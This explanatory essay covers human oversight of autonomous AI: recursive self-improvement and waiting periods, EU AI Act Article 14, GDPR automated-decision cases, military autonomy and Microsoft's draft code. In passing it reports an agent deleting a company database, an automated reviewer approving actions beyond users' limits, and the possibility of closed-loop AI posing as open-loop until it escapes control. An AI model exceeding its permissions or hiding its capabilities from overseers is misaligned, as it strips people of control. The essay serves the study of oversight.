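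### Whether full autonomy is worse everywhere

Mitchell and colleagues show that an agent with more control can go wrong in more ways. But a company choosing between designs also needs to know how likely each harm is, how serious it would be, and what people would do instead of using the agent. The paper contains no measurements of agents at work, so a company can't learn these things from it.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the definition. The paper defines an agent as fully autonomous if it can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that can exceed every limit people have set is hard to defend in any setting, partly because the definition excludes the safest cases. Suppose an agent writes and tests programs overnight on an isolated computer that the company wipes every morning. Nobody watches it, and the worst likely result is wasted electricity. This agent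 is fully autonomous in the ordinary sense that no person can affect the outcome in time, but it doesn't meet the paper's definition because the isolation is a constraint.

Full autonomy, in the ordinary sense, is sometimes clearly better. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, and would be useless if the driver had to approve it first. An airbag is much simpler than an AI agent, but the same reasoning applies to an AI system that has to brake for a child in the road.

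A semi-autonomous system isn't always a safe compromise either. The operator of Uber's test car was supposed to correct its software but was looking at her phone. An attentive driver with no automation would have been safer, and so would software good enough to drive alone. If partial automation makes people stop paying attention, risk may rise when a company first hands over control to a machine, then fall as the machine becomes reliable enough to work without them.

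Human approval is unusually valuable in the nuclear example because a launch is irreversible, the staff had other sensors to check, and real attacks are extremely rare. If false alarms happened once every three years and real attacks once every three centuries, 100 out of every 101 alarms would be false. Even a fairly unreliable person could then prevent a catastrophe by demanding more evidence. The argument for human control is strong for decisions such as launching weapons or cutting off a city's electricity, but it doesn't establish that a person should approve every step of a reversible task.

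### Institutions that need people

Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) argue in *Keep humans in the loop*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, that removing humans from many loops at once could change how institutions treat people, even if each autonomous system works well. They use "loop" for any social system, such as a market or an army, and are concerned that such systems can make everyone worse off. For example, if one country cuts taxes to attract businesses and its neighbours do the same, they all end up with lower taxes than they wanted.

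They suggest that such failures are less severe when the people in a system deal with one another and have some influence over it. Most people have some empathy, so a worker may object to a harmful order and a manager may listen. An army that relies on soldiers has to consider whether they are willing to fight, and casualties draw public attention to a war, but using robots weakens both of these checks.

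Mckernon and Shovelain therefore consider it safer to automate solitary work, such as data entry, than jobs that connect people who would otherwise have no contact. If a supermarket replaces its cashiers with machines, customers should still be able to reach a member of staff. In a comment on the essay, a researcher who studies bureaucracy proposed choosing which tasks to automate rather than which jobs. Officials could then keep the part of their work in which they use discretion to apply rules humanely.

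*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) focuses less on empathy than on how much institutions depend on people. States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people leverage even over leaders who don't care about them. People may lose that leverage if AI takes over the work, even when every system does exactly what its owner wants. The loss can also spread from one area to another, since companies that no longer need workers can still use their wealth to influence politics.

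Suppose a government has 10,000 police officers and needs 6,000 of them to suppress a protest. The plan fails if more than 4,000 refuse. If machines take over nine-tenths of the work, the government needs only 600 officers, and the plan fails only if more than 9,400 refuse.

This argument requires a different kind of human involvement from error-checking. A developer who approves an agent's commands may prevent mistakes, but this gives the public no leverage if the company can switch off the approval prompts at any time. People have leverage only where an institution cannot proceed without them or easily replace them.

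One objection is that human participation has often failed to prevent cruelty. Large numbers of officials and soldiers took part in the mass killings of the twentieth century. Mckernon and Shovelain acknowledge that propaganda can narrow people's empathy. But if it can, the number of people in a system is a poor guide to how humane the system will be.

Laws and elections might still protect people who have little economic leverage. Norway has remained democratic even though its government receives a large income from oil and gas. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so it is only weak evidence about a country that doesn't need its people in any of these roles. AI could also give people new leverage, for instance by helping a citizen understand a 300-page bill before parliament votes on it.

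Mckernon and Shovelain advise individuals to be cautious about automating the jobs they influence, but this is difficult in practice. A shop that keeps its cashiers for the good of society has to pay their wages, while its competitors save the money. By Mckernon and Shovelain's own account of coordination failures, such voluntary restraint is unlikely to last without an agreement that also binds competitors. Neither work measures how much human participation improves institutions, so the size of the danger is uncertain. Still, the mechanism is plausible enough to matter for decisions about automating armies and governments, where people may find it hard to regain lost influence.

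### AI that helps build AI

Removing people could matter most in AI development, because a model that helps build its successor may pass on its faults. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously. The company says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Its engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

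Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported that October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. These figures measure different things and could both be true of one company, because a model can write nearly all of the code while a person decides what most of it should do.

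Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, as one would expect if people's work determines the pace. If all code changes used to take equal time, and the 12% that needed no person now took none, the whole process would be only about 1.14 times as fast (1/0.88). But the share of changes that needed a person, 88%, doesn't show how much people contributed to each one. A sentence of instruction and a week of redesign could count equally, so the human share of the work could shrink greatly while the 88% stayed the same.

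Worley (2024), in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, proposes restricting AI that can improve without a human step. A closed-loop AI can improve itself, whereas someone else has to improve an open-loop one and can apply human judgement when they do. Worley would restrict the right to produce AI that modifies its behaviour without going through a training process that involves a person. He suggests a moratorium, aimed especially at AI that improves itself or trains other AI, and lists five problems with the idea:

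- No real system is completely open-loop, because its actions affect the world it receives information from.
- Someone can combine two or more open-loop systems into a closed one.
- A system can be open at one level and closed at another. A language model's internal settings may stay fixed, for example, while its stored notes change what it does.
- A closed-loop AI could pass for an open-loop one until people can no longer control it.
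- People will keep improving open-loop AI, which may become dangerous anyway.

Worley still thinks the restriction would help, and guesses that it might make people 20% safer. The number has no calculation behind it.

One commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it gains safety by making AI less capable. Worley replied that most AI safety policies do this, and that governments might choose to make that trade. Another commenter pointed out that factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s. Engineers keep these systems safe by limiting how far and how fast the systems can adjust a process. A general ban could therefore prohibit useful machines with a good record.

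The narrower rule, for AI that trains other AI, avoids much of this objection. An error in a factory controller affects one process, whereas an error in training may affect every copy of the next model. But requiring human approval guarantees little if someone can satisfy the rule by signing off on thousands of pages of AI-written training code they cannot understand. For the review to be useful, people need enough time and information to find faults, and the power to stop the next model if they find one.

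### A waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation that include risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on the speed of self-improvement. He recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment that it may extend.

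A fixed wait makes more difference as development speeds up. Suppose the first new model takes 180 days to build, each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, and work on a successor stops during the wait:

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 180 days | 194 days | 255 days |
| Fifth model | 43 days | 57 days | 118 days |
| Tenth model | 7 days | 21 days | 82 days |
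| All ten | 583 days | 723 days | 1,333 days |

A 14-day wait adds only 8% to the development time of the first model but triples the development time of the tenth. A 75-day wait gives people more than two months to study each model, however quickly AI can build the next one. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with an older model while they waited.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six such waits add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the longer wait that Amodei recommends. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly is not enough and the driver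 has to stop.

Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

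The delay is evidence against a strong reading of Gwern's argument, since it shows that a leading company can slow down voluntarily. But Amodei recommends a longer wait than his company adopted, which fits the weaker reading that competition limits how long a company will wait on its own. A waiting period only provides time for human judgement. If the tests in those 14 or 90 days cannot detect a dangerous model, or nobody has the authority to hold it back, the wait delays development without otherwise changing it.

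### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should let very capable AI make decisions for society. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had criticised what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's report on his October lecture, he thinks people in the industry share this view because they consider the outcome inevitable, not because they all consider it good. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views, not OpenAI's.

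On 25 November Mills reported in Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Her unnamed sources said some employees had reached a consensus that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

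Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over life-and-death decisions, though society would need time to adapt. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

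Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it do particular tasks. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills 2026), he thinks giving AI more freedom to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

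The distinction between governing and doing tasks works well for a single car. It is harder to apply to software, because an AI that writes whole programs might write the one that trains its successor. Many separate tasks can also add up to government. An AI that assesses each benefit claim, sets each tax bill and schedules each police patrol leaves elected officials with little to decide, even if nobody voted to put it in charge. In an earlier essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources among people, which looks more like governing than driving a car.

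His charge against his rivals has some merit, but it also applies to Anthropic. In a test by Yang and colleagues, the automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent approved nearly all of the actions that exceeded users' limits. Anthropic's own agent now replaces most human approvals with an automated check by default. Both companies are reducing human involvement in individual actions while promising that humans will control the direction of society. They can do both only if people keep enough information and authority at the societal level to change what the systems do.

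On 30 November OpenAI proposed a different safeguard in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman co-wrote. It calls for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people while continuing to develop smarter AI. Such a limit could help human overseers where a longer wait or another approval would not, because people would have a better chance of understanding what they are judging. But AI already outperforms people at many tasks, so any limit would have to specify which abilities it covers, how to measure them, and who can stop a company that exceeds it.

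## Laws and policies that require human oversight

A company can usually switch off a permission prompt, but some laws require it to keep a person involved. That person's influence depends on having information about the system, the competence to interpret that information, the authority to overrule the system and the time to act. Most current rules define the person's authority more clearly than the time they must have. A law can also establish who is responsible if oversight fails.

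### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, lending and policing. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* sets these requirements:

| Clause | Requirement | What it secures |
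|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | The general duty |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | The goal of oversight |
| 3 | Measures match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer, or both | Responsibility |
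| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Information and competence |
| 4(b) | Overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine | Competence |
| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Information and competence |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority |
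| 4(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Authority |
| 5 | Before a deployer acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, two competent people verify it separately | Competence and authority |

Companies don't have to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk duties yet. The EU amended the Act in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Papers from before the amendment give the start date as August 2026.

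No clause sets a minimum time for a decision. A recruiter with ten seconds for each application still has the power to override the system, as clause 4(d) requires. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed, but no court can test the argument until the duties apply.

The safe-state requirement in clause 4(e) matters because stopping can be dangerous, as when Waymo's cars stood in San Francisco intersections waiting for an answer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that when an agent works in unfamiliar situations, people often cannot specify in advance what should trigger an emergency stop. An agent that takes irreversible actions may also have no safe state to return to. They conclude that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. But the clause could also push providers to limit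 what an agent can do so that it can be stopped safely, for example by making its changes reversible.

Clause 5 adds a check by a second person. If each of two people confirms 30% of false matches, and their errors are unrelated, both will confirm only 9% of them. Two officers who look at the same blurred image and trust the same software will both confirm more than that. The clause also allows EU or national law to waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest.

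Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act still barely obliges deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. That reading is open to challenge because Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which can include those measures.

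A larger gap is that many AI agents don't count as high-risk. An agent that tidies a company's customer database would probably fall outside Article 14, so the article would not require a confirmation prompt before a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

### Proving that oversight worked

Clause 4(b) is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but a violation would be hard to prove. To find that an overseer relied too much on a machine, a court needs to know what the right decision was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the right decision is often unclear when the issue is fairness. In hiring, for instance, the provider and the employer may define a fair selection differently, and the Act does not settle whether the overseer must follow the provider's definition. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable proof.

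Records of what a system did may not show whether a human could have intervened, a question Janssen (2026) considers in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. For example, a basic log might show that an agent deleted a table at 14:03 and that its permissions allowed this, but not whether anyone had the authority to stop the deletion or how much time they had to do so. The company has to record both if it wants to show later that a human was able to intervene.

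Janssen's argument rests on logic, and a planned experiment with three panels of experts has not yet produced results. His suggestion would still help with the problem of time. If companies had to record how long an overseer had for each decision, a regulator could at least identify overseers who had too little time to do their job.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

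Courts have made it harder for companies to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a negative score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is already an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

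The court wanted to close a gap in people's access to information. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank could not because it didn't know. Adding a clerk at the bank therefore does not exempt the score from Article 22.

The test is how much people rely on a score, whether or not they are right to. If a score becomes more accurate, a sensible bank will follow it more often, which makes the score more likely to count as the decision. Accurate scores can still be legal under the exceptions, but a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person at the end of the process.

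A case brought by Uber drivers tested what that person has to do. Uber told an Amsterdam court that a specialised team investigated signals of fraud and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023. Fountain Court Chambers reports that it found the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated. The first court had relied on Uber's explanation of its procedure, while the Court of Appeal considered what the reviews amounted to in practice.

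In a separate case in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that Uber had, without human intervention, suspended drivers over suspected fraud and suspended or permanently deactivated others over low ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French authority, received the original complaint. Uber says it will appeal. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

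The Dutch authority drafted a definition of meaningful intervention in 2025. Under the draft, according to PPC Land, reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. This is better than requiring reviewers to refuse a certain share of cases, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system should rarely refuse. But a regulator then has to examine individual cases to find out whether reviewers approved something they should have stopped.

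### Green's case against oversight rules

Human oversight may not protect people even when the reviewer is sincere. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, studied 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how officials should use algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that the official can overrule the algorithm, understands it and considers other information. Green found that none of them defines "meaningful", and that most research shows people cannot reliably do what any of the three kinds of policy expects.

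Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often do so to detain defendants whose scores supported release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of a system's recommendations don't reliably help, because in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

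Green's second argument is that a rule requiring oversight can do harm by making a bad system acceptable. Suppose an algorithm would wrongly refuse benefits to 1,000 of 10,000 applicants. An agency would reject it at that error rate, but adopts it because it expects caseworkers to correct 80% of the errors, leaving 200. If they correct only 20%, 800 people are wrongly refused benefits. The caseworkers have prevented 200 errors, but the agency would not have used the algorithm without the promise of oversight.

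Green finds the same false comfort in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as its score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, so a score that changes none is useless.

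Oversight rules can also shift blame from an agency's leaders to the official who signs a wrong decision, even though the leaders choose the algorithm and decide how many cases each official handles. The AI Act partly avoids this by placing its oversight duties on providers and deployers rather than on the individual overseer, but it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining that person.

### An experiment on discrimination

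Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to help protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. The European Commission (2025) reports an experiment that tested whether overseers can do this. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

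The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but no less bias about nationality. Improving the AI therefore reduced gender bias that oversight had not prevented, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected their choices.

The result also fits the earlier calculation, which weighed the AI errors a person corrects against the right answers they overturn. With two options, a person who rejects good and bad advice at the same rate improves on the AI only if it is wrong more than half the time.

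People miss discrimination partly because it may be invisible in a single case. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting 60% of women and 50% of equally qualified men. A recruiter who sees ten of each will typically see six women and five men rejected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, someone would need to compare nearly 400 women with nearly 400 men. An auditor with access to all the decisions can make that comparison, unlike a recruiter who approves them one by one.

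People can do better when they have a larger role. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that recruiters produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than an AI's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who went through the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. These recruiters could add people the AI had left out, which they could not have done by only accepting or rejecting its suggestions.

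### Green's alternative and the replies to him

Green proposes that governments use institutional oversight rather than drop human oversight and let algorithms decide alone. This oversight starts before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. It then publishes the justification, and may use the algorithm only after public review and approval. If the evidence is missing, the agency may not use the algorithm.

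This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. In the benefits example, the agency would have to test its caseworkers on known errors, and would find that they correct 20% of the errors rather than 80%. The AI Act has a weaker requirement that some deployers assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment doesn't need democratic approval, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that many private uses are exempt.

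Oversight may also serve purposes other than accuracy. A woman whose benefits stop because a computer has misidentified her needs an official who can listen and restore them, which a public review two years earlier can't do. Her case is a good argument for a right of appeal to a person, though Green warns that such a right helps only people who know about it and are able to wait.

The evidence on human overseers is also more mixed than a general rule against relying on them would suggest. Green himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overruled many of an algorithm's errors. The Copenhagen recruiters made their lists fairer. These cases suggest that some proposals would pass Green's test. They don't refute him, because he asks agencies for this kind of evidence.

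A third difficulty is that approval happens at one point in time, while the system may later change or meet cases nobody tested. Public approval therefore needs continuing measurement and somebody with the power to withdraw the system. Green's proposal is strongest as a condition for adopting an algorithm, but much of the oversight still has to happen after adoption.

### Meaningful human control

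In the debate on weapons, campaigners have called since 2013 for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase is popular partly because governments can disagree about what it means. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
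- Tracing: at least one person in the system's design or use understands what it can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a commander launches a weapon that destroys tanks, and a tank crew surrenders. The commander would see the surrender as a reason not to fire. If neither the weapon nor anyone supervising it can respond, the tracking condition fails, even though a person chose to launch the weapon. The tracing condition may also fail if the commander doesn't understand how the weapon recognises tanks, and the engineers who understand this never expected it to operate near tractors.

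Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A well-tested defensive system that fires only at missiles over open sea could meet both. The account also explains why a person in the loop can lack control, since an officer who approves every target from a list without understanding it could meet neither condition. It's less helpful as a legal test, because both conditions can be met to different degrees, and lawyers would have to settle whose reasons count and how much understanding is enough.

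### The Patriot shootdowns

An accident during the invasion of Iraq shows how little a human decision may add. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile diving at the battery. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide, and they approved the launch.

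The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery was missing some identification codes and had limited contact with other units, so the crew knew little about the wider situation. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The aircraft's own identification equipment had probably failed. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

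The crew had authority but lacked information, time and suitable training. The system also failed the tracking condition, because a decisive reason not to shoot, that the aircraft was friendly, never reached it or the crew.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, without realising that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire by itself once they were.

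Friendly flights also vastly outnumbered enemy missile attacks. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the system misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms for every nine real ones, and a crew trained to trust every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time.

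In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. According to Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), he had 30 minutes, understood the system's limits and had the power to act on his doubts. They argue that people who supervise today's far faster systems will rarely be in that position, and that governments should first ask whether autonomy is suitable for the task. Petrov's success supports giving people time before an irreversible decision, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a crew with one minute.

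### American policy and the UN negotiations

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this requirement without anyone approving each strike, by choosing where, when and against what to use a weapon and then letting it select targets within those limits. The directive also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand, so it gives people some competence and information as well as authority.

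The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. However, it exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, a role similar to that of the Patriot batteries in 2003. The exemption has a practical reason, since a missile may arrive before anyone can deliberate. But the extra review can then be missing where operators have the least time, which makes testing and training more important.

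Countries have not agreed on an international standard. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva decided to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to prepare a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

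The drafters could require human approval of each attack, but the Patriot cases suggest that this would achieve little unless the person also has enough time and information. They could also follow the International Committee of the Red Cross, which since 2021 has recommended banning weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the targets, area and duration of use for others. Such limits don't depend on how quickly an operator reacts. But inspectors may find them hard to verify, because a software update could remove a limit without changing the weapon's appearance.

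### Microsoft's draft code

Laws such as Article 14 place duties on companies, but a company can also try to design its models to defer to people. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

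The second requirement addresses a common kind of accident. Under Microsoft's draft, an agent that hit a credentials problem like the one at PocketOS should stop and leave the task unfinished. This would give people time to respond, so nobody would need to notice the danger within nine seconds.

The draft mainly secures human authority over the model. In Carey and Everitt's terms, it calls for obedience, but people also have to be vigilant. A model that accepts every shutdown order is no safer if its overseer never sees a reason to give one. An obedient model can also serve a bad purpose, so it matters whom it obeys. Article 14 and the draft could complement each other, since the article requires providers to give overseers the means to understand and monitor a system, while the draft is meant to make the system comply when they intervene.

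Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model trained on a rule may still not recognise every situation the rule covers. The ranking could also lose Microsoft business, because a customer may prefer a rival's agent that finds a way to finish the job. Microsoft can change its code if it loses too much business. Once Article 14 applies, a provider that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
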